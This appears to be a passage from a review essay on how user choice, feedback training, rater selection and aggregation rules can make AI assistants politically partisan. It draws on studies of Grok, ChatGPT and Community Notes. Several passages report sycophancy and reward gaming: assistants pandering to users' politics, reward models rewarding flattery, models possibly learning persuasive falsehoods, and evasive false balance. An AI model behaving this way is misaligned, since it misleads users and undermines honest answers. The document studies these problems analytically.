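Separate audiences can make models diverge only if such audiences exist. *Political identity drives choice of large language models* (2026), a companion experiment by five of the same six researchers, examined whether they do. Törnberg and colleagues summarise its main results. In it, 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems and later chose a system to help them with a task that paid them for accuracy. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see brand names or neutral labels, and to begin with political or general-knowledge questions.

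Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The party gap in choices was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 in the later one, even though the later task paid people for correct answers.

People also tended to return to a system they had previously preferred. About 71% did so, compared with the 25% expected if they had picked among four at random. The researchers' calculations imply a rate of about 77% when people could see brand names and 65% when they couldn't. Familiar names therefore seem to increase loyalty, but most of it remained without them, and some of those people may have returned because they thought one system gave better answers.

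With two models and two parties of equal size, a gap of 19.9 points would give each model an audience split about 60 to 40, which is much less uneven than the 90/10 audiences in the training experiment. In the pooling test, audiences with a split like that produced 10.0% disagreement instead of 31.9%. With more models, a similar gap could produce a more uneven split. If 35% of Republicans and 15% of Democrats chose the same model out of four, the gap would be 20 points and 70% of that model's users would be Republican.

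Similar sorting seems to happen outside the laboratory. *@Grok Is This True?*, a study of people who ask chatbots to check claims on X, found that those who ask Grok are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse is true of Perplexity. The two chatbots gave a post the same rating only 52.6% of the time. The companies' reputations may matter as much as the answers, because people's reactions to Grok's verdicts split along party lines when they knew the verdicts were Grok's.

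### When small differences grow

Törnberg and colleagues then asked what would happen if users repeatedly chose between models and the models trained on their users' feedback each time. A model slightly to the right might attract more Republicans, learn from them and move further right, which would attract still more Republicans. They call this the "centrifugal alignment spiral" and simulated it with 5,000 users and four models over 100 rounds.

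Each user *i* has a fixed position *x* between −1 (left) and 1 (right), and each model *m* has a position *z* on the same scale. Half the users cluster around −0.4 and half around 0.4, while the models start close to the centre. The chance that a user picks a model is:

$$P_{im} = \frac{e^{-\alpha|x_i - z_m|}}{\sum_k e^{-\alpha|x_i - z_k|}}$$

The number α measures how much users care about political closeness. If it is zero, they choose at random. After each round, every model moves towards the average feedback of its own users, written *f* with a bar:

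$$z_m^{\text{new}} = z_m + \eta\,(\bar{f}_m - z_m) - \lambda z_m$$

Here η is how strongly the model responds to feedback, and λ is how strongly the developer pulls it back to a neutral baseline. In the main version of the simulation, α is 4, η is 0.05 and λ is 0.01.

Under these settings, small initial differences grew, and models that began slightly to the left or right of their rivals nearly always stayed on that side. The differences mostly disappeared when the researchers shuffled the feedback, so that users still chose by politics but each model learned from a random set of users. Pooling the feedback had a similar effect. Stronger regularisation (a larger λ) reduced the differences, and a tendency to return to the same model increased them.

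The equations show why growth isn't inevitable. Suppose the four models average out at the centre and one of them is at 0.05. For small differences like this, its users' average position is approximately 0.41 × α × 0.05, because users are on average about 0.41 from the centre. If α is 4, that comes to 0.082. The users are further right than the model, so their feedback pulls it right. If α is 2, the average is 0.041, and the same process pulls the model back to the centre. In general, a small difference grows only if:

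$$\eta\,(0.41\alpha - 1) > \lambda$$

This approximation follows from Törnberg and colleagues' equations, though they don't give it themselves. With the main settings, α must be above roughly 2.9. Without any pull toward the baseline, it must still be above about 2.4, however strongly the models respond to feedback.

The companion experiment can't show whether real users are that sensitive, because the same gap in choices could come from people who care a lot about a small political difference or a little about a large one. The researchers therefore calculated α under two assumptions about how far each model seems to be from the midpoint between the two models.

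| Party gap in choices | Assumed distance from the midpoint | α | Small differences grow, with the main η and λ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.3 points | 0.10 | 1.03 | No |
| 10.3 points | 0.05 | 2.07 | No |
| 19.9 points | 0.10 | 2.02 | No |
| 19.9 points | 0.05 | 4.03 | Yes |

By this approximation, only the most sensitive of the four cases produces a spiral, and it is the case closest to the main simulation. Loyalty could cause a spiral in some of the others. The researchers also found plausible cases both with and without a spiral, and they don't predict that the market for AI will split.

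The simulation provides little evidence about extremism. Its users never change their opinions, and a model that learns from a stable audience can become more partisan than it was but settles closer to the centre than its average user. With the main settings, it stops about five-sixths of the way from the centre to the average user's position.

*Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) analyses a more general mathematical model, in which users move to whichever service works best for them and services retrain on whoever uses them. The only stable outcomes are ones in which each group of users ends up with a single service. This can be good for users, since people who write code and people who write poetry may both gain if one assistant specialises in code and another in poetry. The benefit is much less clear if the groups are supporters of different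 parties and the services specialise in telling them what they already believe.

### The link nobody has tested

The spiral requires users to notice the political differences that training produces and to choose models because of them. No experiment has tested whether they do. In the companion study, people chose among existing commercial systems, which differ in writing style, accuracy and reputation as well as politics. The trained copies may differ too little for a typical user to notice, since the average partisan gap was less than 0.05.

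Some evidence makes the link plausible. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026) examines fact-checking chatbots that relied on different websites and matched or opposed a participant's politics. Participants perceived some bots as closer to their own views than others. When they could choose a bot, their choices were consistent with earlier findings that people favour fact-checkers who confirm what they think. But the difference between the bots came from the sources the researchers gave them, not from user feedback.

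Törnberg and colleagues propose a direct test, in which people would choose between the Democratic-trained and Republican-trained copies without knowing which was which. If Democrats and Republicans made similar choices, training on feedback could still make models partisan, but it would be hard to see how the spiral could start without brand names or publicity.

### Pooling and its limits

A company that wants to prevent a split can pool feedback from all its users, or balance it so that each party counts equally. It can also check before release how feedback from a different audience would have changed the model. These steps don't help much if Democrats mostly use one company's assistant and Republicans another's. Törnberg and colleagues suggest shared reference data and independent audits, but a company has little reason to make its product less appealing to its own customers.

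Pooling also leaves open whose preferences the shared model should follow. Suppose 95% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans approve of one answer, while 65% of each party approve of another. The first has the higher average, 70%, even if each party supplies half the ratings. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) instead treats an answer as neutral when people on both sides approve of it, and tests this with 7,434 participants. A reward based on the lower of the two approval rates would favour the second answer. It would also depend less on which party supplied more ratings, as long as the developer knew the raters' politics and had enough raters from each side.

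### One model that answers by party

Another way to keep both parties on the same model is to let it answer them differently. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that pooling raters' preferences serves an average user who may not exist. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications, a model trained on their pooled preferences learns to be direct with everyone, while a personalised model could satisfy both groups.

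Törnberg and colleagues trained one copy of each model on a balanced mixture of Democratic and Republican preferences, and labelled every example with the user's party. With the labels, a model could learn both sets of preferences, which would otherwise largely cancel out.

Mistral adapted its answers somewhat to the user's party. Telling it that the user was a Democrat or a Republican changed its answer on 19% to 24% of new questions, with an average partisan gap of about 0.05 to 0.08. The same labels changed only 3% to 4% of Qwen's answers, with almost no partisan direction, and GPT-OSS's results varied with the prompt. One-sided audiences had affected Mistral least and Qwen most, which hints that a model may adapt either to the individual user's party or to its audience as a whole. This evidence is weak because there was only one training run per model.

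If people can get answers they like from a shared model, they have less reason to leave it for a partisan one. But the partisan separation may then occur within the shared model. A Democrat and a Republican who both use Mistral could receive different accounts of the same issue, and neither would have any reason to suspect it.

Weak personalisation of this kind already occurs in ChatGPT. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 users put the same questions to their own accounts with memory on and off, just before the 2026 midterm elections. Memory moved the answers about 0.1 standard deviations towards the user's party. The effect is small and the results are preliminary. ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised.

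Personalisation may also favour one side. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that Grok accommodated conservative users but gave liberals centrist answers, sometimes even on issues where the user had revealed no opinion. Such an assistant both panders and has an overall lean. The lean grew between versions because the newer Grok no longer accommodated liberals on abortion but still accommodated conservatives.

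Users can't fully protect themselves by being sceptical. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* presents a theoretical model of an AI whose objective is both to be accurate and to tell people what they would like to believe. Users who understand this can correct for the predictable slant, but they still learn less because the advice changes less when the facts change. Users who don't understand it mistake the AI's agreement for evidence that they are right.

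Gârbacea acknowledges the danger of filter bubbles and proposes "bounded personalization", in which a model adapts to each user within safety limits that apply to everyone. Safety limits alone would not prevent political tailoring, since an answer that leans towards either party is rarely unsafe. A stricter limit would let the model adapt its length, vocabulary and examples to the user, but require it to make the same factual claims, with the same confidence, to supporters of both parties. Most of the benefits Gârbacea describes, such as simpler explanations for beginners, would remain.

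## How raters differ from followers

The people who reward polarising posts on Twitter either chose to follow the account or came across the post and wanted to react. A developer can instead pay people to judge an assistant's answers. Whether paid raters reward the same things depends on who they are and what the developer asks them.

### What people retweet and what they approve of

Heltzel and Laurin (2024), in *Why Twitter Sometimes Rewards What Most People Disapprove of*, compared Twitter's rewards with the preferences of the wider public. They started with 6,135 tweets by US senators, which research assistants sorted by hand. A tweet counted as constructive if the senator described or called for good-faith contact with opponents, and as dismissive if the senator rejected opponents or their views outright. Only 445 of the tweets fell into either group, according to Heltzel (2023), a doctoral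 thesis that reports the same studies in full.

| Sample | Type of tweet | Number | Average likes | Average retweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected in 2018 | Constructive | 198 | 909 | 285 |
| Collected in 2018 | Dismissive | 76 | 2,588 | 804 |
| Collected in 2018 | Neither | 4,726 | 769 | 259 |
| Collected in 2021 | Constructive | 53 | 1,051 | 172 |
| Collected in 2021 | Dismissive | 118 | 3,038 | 693 |
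| Collected in 2021 | Neither | 964 | 2,459 | 634 |

A few viral tweets can distort averages like these. But dismissive tweets still received more retweets and likes than constructive ones after adjustment for the senator's party, ideology, follower count and other factors. The gap was 0.9 to 1.0 standard deviations for retweets and 0.55 to 0.75 for likes.

Every tweet in the 2021 sample mentioned opponents. Tweets that were neither constructive nor dismissive did almost as well as dismissive ones, while constructive tweets did far worse. Rathje and colleagues found that words about the other side bring retweets, but this doesn't seem to hold when a politician offers to work with it.

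The public's tastes differed from those of followers. Across two studies with a total of 856 people, participants if anything preferred politicians' constructive tweets, but the preference is weak. According to Heltzel, people favoured constructive statements written by the researchers but showed no overall preference in three experiments based on senators' real tweets.

To explain the mismatch, Heltzel and Laurin showed 323 people tweets by senators from their own party and collected 4,571 judgements. Of these people, 156 said they frequently liked or retweeted politicians' posts. Such people are rare, making up about 7% of the 2,128 people the researchers had to screen to find them. Some participants said whether they would have liked or retweeted each tweet, some said how much they approved of it, and the rest rated their warmth towards the senator.

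The table gives the first two results in standard deviations. A positive number means people favoured constructive tweets. The last row follows from Heltzel's estimates if frequent reactors make up 7% of the public.

| Group | Would like or retweet | Approve |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent reactors | −0.21 | −0.27 |
| Everyone else | −0.12 | +0.28 |
| The public as a whole | −0.13 | +0.24 |

Heltzel and Laurin offer two explanations, and these results support both. People who react often are an unrepresentative minority who prefer dismissive tweets. Everyone else approves more of constructive tweets but admits to being slightly more likely to reward dismissive ones.

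Because of the second explanation, a developer can't fix a reward based on reactions just by recruiting a representative sample. If a cross-section of the public used Twitter's buttons, dismissive tweets would still score higher. Asking frequent reactors what they approve of wouldn't help either. Other tweets would score higher only if the developer changed both who gives feedback and what they are asked.

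The second explanation is less certain than the first. Heltzel had not predicted it, and the preference is small (−0.12) and based on what people imagined doing. But the gap between what these people approved of and what they said they would reward was much larger (0.40) and is unlikely to be due to chance. Heltzel suggests that people conform to what they think is normal on Twitter. They may also approve of a senator meeting opponents but not think it worth sharing.

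Frequent reactors were more politically extreme than other participants, and more extreme participants tended to oppose compromise. In a further study, 261 people rated how senators came across in their tweets, and Heltzel matched these ratings with the earlier judgements. Frequent reactors disliked tweets that seemed to treat opponents' views as reasonable. Other participants didn't mind this, and preferred tweets that made the senator seem cooperative and rational.

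Kistner, Heseltine and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Partisanship and Representation in Online Congressional Communication*, found a similar conflict in a much larger collection, which includes over 5 million tweets by members of Congress from 2009 to 2022. Negative and partisan messages received more positive feedback, although experiments and other evidence suggest that voters disapprove of them. The researchers call this the "social media feedback mirage", because a politician who treats likes as an opinion poll will misjudge voters. *Incivility Diminishes Interest in What Politicians Have to Say* reports an experiment with about 1,500 people. Those who had read a politician's uncivil tweets were less likely to choose to hear more from that politician than from another in the same party, but the effect was small (0.17 standard deviations).

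### Followers, paid raters and chat users

People who use an assistant and sometimes rate its answers share some features with followers and others with paid raters.

| | Followers on X | Paid raters | Ordinary chat users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Choose the account, then choose whether to react | The developer hires them | Choose the assistant, then choose whether to react |
| Public reactions | Yes, for retweets and replies | No | No |
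| Ways to show disapproval | No single button that the author sees | Reject an answer or give it a low score | A thumbs-down, if the assistant has one |
| Comparison of two answers | No | Usually | Rarely |
| Instructions | None | Often detailed | None |
| Reaction spreads the content | Yes, for retweets | No | No |
| Audience grows with success | Yes, if posts attract followers | No | Possibly, if answers attract users |

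The users who react to a chatbot's answers may be unusual. Heart reactions are so rare on Meta's chatbot that a small group of users could supply much of the feedback. It isn't known whether the users who rate political answers are as extreme as those who often retweet senators. Developers can recruit paid raters from both parties, though many may not.

Keeping ratings private may do less to stop people rewarding polarising content than it seems. Heltzel's participants said in a private survey that they would reward dismissive tweets. They were imagining pressing buttons in public, but some of the same habits could carry over to giving an AI's response a thumbs-up.

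X's "not interested" button sends feedback to the recommender but not to the author, so followers still lack the dislike button whose effects Konovalova and colleagues modelled. A heart button doesn't show authors disapproval either, because a missing heart could mean anger or indifference.

Hearts can reflect the topic or the user's mood, and having raters compare two answers to the same question avoids this problem. But while a follower can ignore posts they find too partisan, a rater who finds both answers too partisan must still pick one, and training will then reward the one they pick.

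The most useful difference may be that raters get instructions, which can change what they judge. Asking ordinary people whether they approved of a tweet, instead of whether they would like or retweet it, moved their preference by 0.40 standard deviations towards constructive tweets. A developer can similarly tell raters to judge accuracy or fairness. Frequent reactors, however, preferred dismissive tweets whichever question they answered, so instructions may not change the preferences of a very partisan group of raters.

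A retweet also shows the post to more people, who may retweet it too. For famous accounts, this extra reach explains little of why attacks get more retweets. Heltzel estimates that one retweet by a typical user adds at most 0.05% to the audience of a typical senator's tweet. At that rate, the 693 retweets of an average dismissive tweet in 2021 would add about 35%, and the 172 retweets of a constructive one about 9%. The dismissive tweet's audience would be only about a quarter larger, but it got four times as many retweets. Extra reach matters more for an unknown commentator, because one retweet can double their audience. Rating an AI's answer doesn't show it to anyone else, although training on many ratings can change what millions of people read.

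Success can also change who reacts, by attracting partisan followers to a commentator or partisan users to an assistant. A developer's paid raters stay the same however popular the model becomes.

When a developer replaces paid raters with users' reactions, the judgements stay private, but the developer no longer controls who judges the responses or what criteria they use.

### The politics of reward models

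If raters lean to one side, a reward model trained on their choices may lean the same way. In early work on finished language models, Santurkar and colleagues (2023) found, according to Gârbacea, that the models' opinions matched those of liberal, educated and Western people more closely than those of other groups. Later work examined reward models. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) cites Fulay and colleagues (2024) among the evidence that these models pick up social biases from accidental patterns in preference data.

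Elle tested seven open reward models on 493 questions from surveys of Americans. For each question, Elle converted the model's scores for the possible answers into percentages, using the same formula that turns scores into preferences in the Bradley–Terry model. The match between a model and a group of people is then:

$$A = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W(D_M(q),\, D_G(q))}{N-1}\right)$$

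Here *Q* is the set of questions, *D_M* is the model's distribution of answers, *D_G* is the group's, and *N* is the number of possible answers. *W* is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps along the answer scale needed to turn one distribution into the other. A perfect match scores 1.

The reward models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, and matched people with more extreme political ideologies relatively badly, so they did not simply lean left. The order from best- to worst-matched group was largely the same across the seven models. For political parties, the average correlation between the models' rankings was 0.83, where 1 means an identical order. Elle also found no evidence that prompt instructions could steer the models away from their biases.

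The method may explain part of this. If a reward model scores "support" 0.1 points above "oppose", the scores convert to 52.5% and 47.5%, which resemble the answers of an evenly divided group. A 2-point gap converts to 88% and 12%, which resemble those of a group that mostly agrees. Reward models that give the two answers similar scores could therefore seem to match moderate or divided groups and to mismatch strong partisans on either side.

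Not all of a reward model's values come from raters. Developers usually build one from an existing language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) concludes that biases from that model's original training carry over. This finding makes it harder to infer raters' politics from a reward model's scores. A cleaner test would train several reward models from the same language model, each on the judgements of a different group.

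### Do raters prefer balanced political answers?

Americans of both parties think most assistants lean left, and they may prefer answers that don't. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall gave 30 political questions to 24 models and had 10,007 Americans compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. Google's Gemini models seemed the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. According to Stanford's business school, people saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as leaning left.

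Hall describes a later round of the research in *AI's Political Architecture*. People judged Elon Musk's Grok to be the furthest left of the models released by late summer 2025. Republicans and Democrats each rated answers that leaned towards their own party more highly than members of the other party did. But Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave much higher quality ratings to answers that evaluators had judged unslanted.

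This is encouraging, but it may partly reflect that an answer can look unslanted to someone who agrees with it. Similarly, participants in Rathje, Ye and colleagues' experiments thought a chatbot that validated their views was unbiased. Establishing the slant of each answer before anyone rates it is safer.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* describes an experiment that did this. The researchers took 200 questions on 20 issues from Reddit posts, some neutral and some heavily loaded. They had GPT-5.4 answer each question from one side, from the other side, and with a short paragraph for each side, and they also collected ordinary answers from five models. Participants rated their approval of the answers without knowing how they were produced. The table converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and groups people by their position on each issue, not by party.

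| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, ordinary | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, ordinary | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 |

People liked arguments for their own side best, but only a little more than the balanced answer. These figures imply how one-sided a group of raters has to be before the average score favours a partisan answer. If a share *c* of the raters takes the conservative side, the conservative answer beats the balanced one when:

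$$0.74c + 0.48(1-c) \;>\; 0.68c + 0.69(1-c)$$

This requires *c* to exceed about 0.78, and the liberal answer has the same threshold. Raters split 60/40 would therefore reward balance. An audience split 90/10, like those in Törnberg and colleagues' training experiment, would reward partisanship, and the followers of a partisan account might too.

The threshold depends on the issue. On abortion, conservatives' approval dropped by 26% when the answer included both sides. The researchers attribute this to people objecting to the other side being included at all. One participant who disliked a balanced answer about school vouchers wrote that the issue did not have two sides. The one-sided answers argued for a position without insulting opponents, so the experiment can't show how raters would respond to hostility.

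Existing collections of ratings can't fill this gap. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* considers two, PRISM and Community Alignment. In PRISM, each participant wrote their own questions, so supporters and opponents of a policy did not rate the same answers. Community Alignment contains no political prompts. Public voting sites, where visitors choose between two anonymous answers, might have suitable data, but there seems to be no published study of what their visitors prefer in answers to political questions.

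### When 60 raters outvote 40

Even with good raters, a developer has to decide how to combine their judgements. Suppose 100 people rate a partisan answer and a balanced one from 0 to 10. Sixty give the partisan answer 8 and the balanced one 7. The other 40 give the partisan answer 1 and the balanced one 6. The table compares three rules for choosing between the answers, first with this 60–40 split and then with a 90–10 split.

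| Rule | Partisan and balanced, 60/40 | Winner, 60/40 | Partisan and balanced, 90/10 | Winner, 90/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority choice | 60 votes and 40 votes | Partisan | 90 votes and 10 votes | Partisan |
| Average score | 5.2 and 6.6 | Balanced | 7.3 and 6.9 | Partisan |
| Score from the less satisfied group | 1 and 6 | Balanced | 1 and 6 | Balanced |

Ordinary RLHF is closest to majority choice, because it usually learns from choices between two answers. The Bradley–Terry model would convert the 60–40 vote into a lead of about 0.41 points for the partisan answer, but it cannot record how strongly the minority objects. If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.1, ideal training would produce the partisan answer 98% of the time.

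Average scores reflect strong objections, but people can exaggerate their objections, and a large enough majority still outweighs the minority. Requiring approval from both groups protects the minority whatever its size. But it also lets the minority block an answer that nearly everyone else wants, and the result depends on how the developer defines the groups.

A rule that rewards only agreement can also reward evasion. If one side rejects a well-established fact, leaving it out may raise the lower of the two sides' scores. Hall cites an extreme case of excessive neutrality from February 2024, when someone asked Gemini whether Musk's tweets or Hitler had harmed society more and it answered that it was up to each individual to decide. Hall argues that assistants should present competing values fairly but state a factual conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming.

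*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* proposes a rule that first discards any answer if another does better with one side and no worse with the other. From the remaining answers, it picks the one with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval. The first step prevents the rule from choosing an answer that both sides dislike equally when a better one is available. The balanced answer won on 60% of the issues, and no other type won on more than 15%.

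Any such rule involves value judgements. Gârbacea cites Arrow's impossibility theorem, a 1950 proof that no method of combining people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions at once. Gârbacea acknowledges that the theorem doesn't apply directly to the scores in RLHF, but a developer still has to decide whose objections should count.

### Training on approval from both sides

The largest attempt to reward a language model for approval across political divides is in Community Notes on X, the same platform where politicians' dismissive posts have earned many retweets. Community Notes lets volunteers add short explanations to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. X shows a note to everyone only if people who normally disagree find it helpful.

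Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, describe the core of the method. The algorithm predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as:

$$r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

The term μ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, and *i* with the subscript *u* is how generously the user rates. The two *f* terms represent the viewpoints of the user and the note. The algorithm learns these viewpoints from patterns in past ratings, so users don't have to state their party. The remaining term, *i* with the subscript *n*, is the note's helpfulness score.

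For example, suppose we leave out the first two terms and give users on one side a viewpoint of 1 and users on the other −1. Everyone on the first side rates a partisan note 1, and everyone on the second rates it 0. The formula fits these ratings with a helpfulness score of 0.5 and a note viewpoint of 0.5. A note that both sides rate 0.8 gets a helpfulness score of 0.8 and a viewpoint of 0. If 90% of raters belong to the first side, the partisan note has the higher average rating, at 0.9, but its helpfulness score is still 0.5.

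Li and colleagues proposed using this score to train language models, a method they call "reinforcement learning from community feedback". A reward model would predict how different types of user would rate a draft, and the developer would use those predictions to calculate the draft's expected helpfulness score and reward the language model accordingly. The researchers also warned that a model might learn to write false but persuasive notes with convincing sources, or settle on a bland style that offends nobody. To counter blandness, they suggested an extra reward for novel notes.

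*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI writer that X's Community Notes team has since built, which uses raters' judgements. One of its models is a version of Grok trained further on what people had found helpful. The system picks posts, drafts several notes and submits those most likely to succeed. It deletes a note if the early ratings are poor, and people still decide which notes appear.

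In June 2026, this writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed to everyone, but its notes received only 22% of ratings. Twenty-nine per cent of the ratings on its notes went to notes that X later showed, compared with 17% for the best human writers. So a language model can win approval across political divides on a large scale from self-selected volunteers. It helps that the volunteers judge whether a note is helpful rather than whether they want to share it, and that X favours notes that political opponents agree are helpful.

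It is unclear how much of the success comes from training. Miller and colleagues evaluated the whole system, and its filters and early deletions would improve the results even if the extra training had no effect. Li and Bakker (2026), whose field test Miller and colleagues summarise, also found that AI-written notes did better than the human average after accounting for how many ratings each note received.

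Approval also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, but training a model to win approval might weaken the link between approval and accuracy. Notes usually correct a specific claim with evidence, so political opponents can agree on them more easily than on an assistant's answer about whether abortion should be legal.

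### Why paid raters don't solve the problem

Hiring raters gives a developer more control, but raters can still reward the wrong things. They bring their own politics, and the formula that combines their choices may favour the larger group's preferences. They may also reward answers that agree with them, as the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiment did. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined a sample of the ratings used to train four reward models and found that superficial features appeared at different rates in preferred and rejected answers. Reward models can learn to use these features as shortcuts, so a flattering answer may score well even if the raters' instructions never mentioned flattery.

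Companies are also adding reactions from ordinary users, as OpenAI and Meta did. Han and colleagues filtered the hearts data only lightly, to avoid introducing unexpected biases. They paired each of their three reward models with its own set of prompts, so if a political question appeared only in the hearts set, neither the helpfulness nor the safety reward would have scored its answers.

Clicks and hearts can differ from what users would say if asked directly, as Milli and colleagues found with political tweets. A company could check for this difference in an assistant by asking a random sample of its users whether they approve of a political answer, then reporting the results separately for each political side.

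Pooling helps only if the assistant learns one way of answering for everybody. If it adapts to each user, only that user's approval matters, and in the approval figures above, the one-sided answer scores 0.06 points higher with a user who has taken a side.
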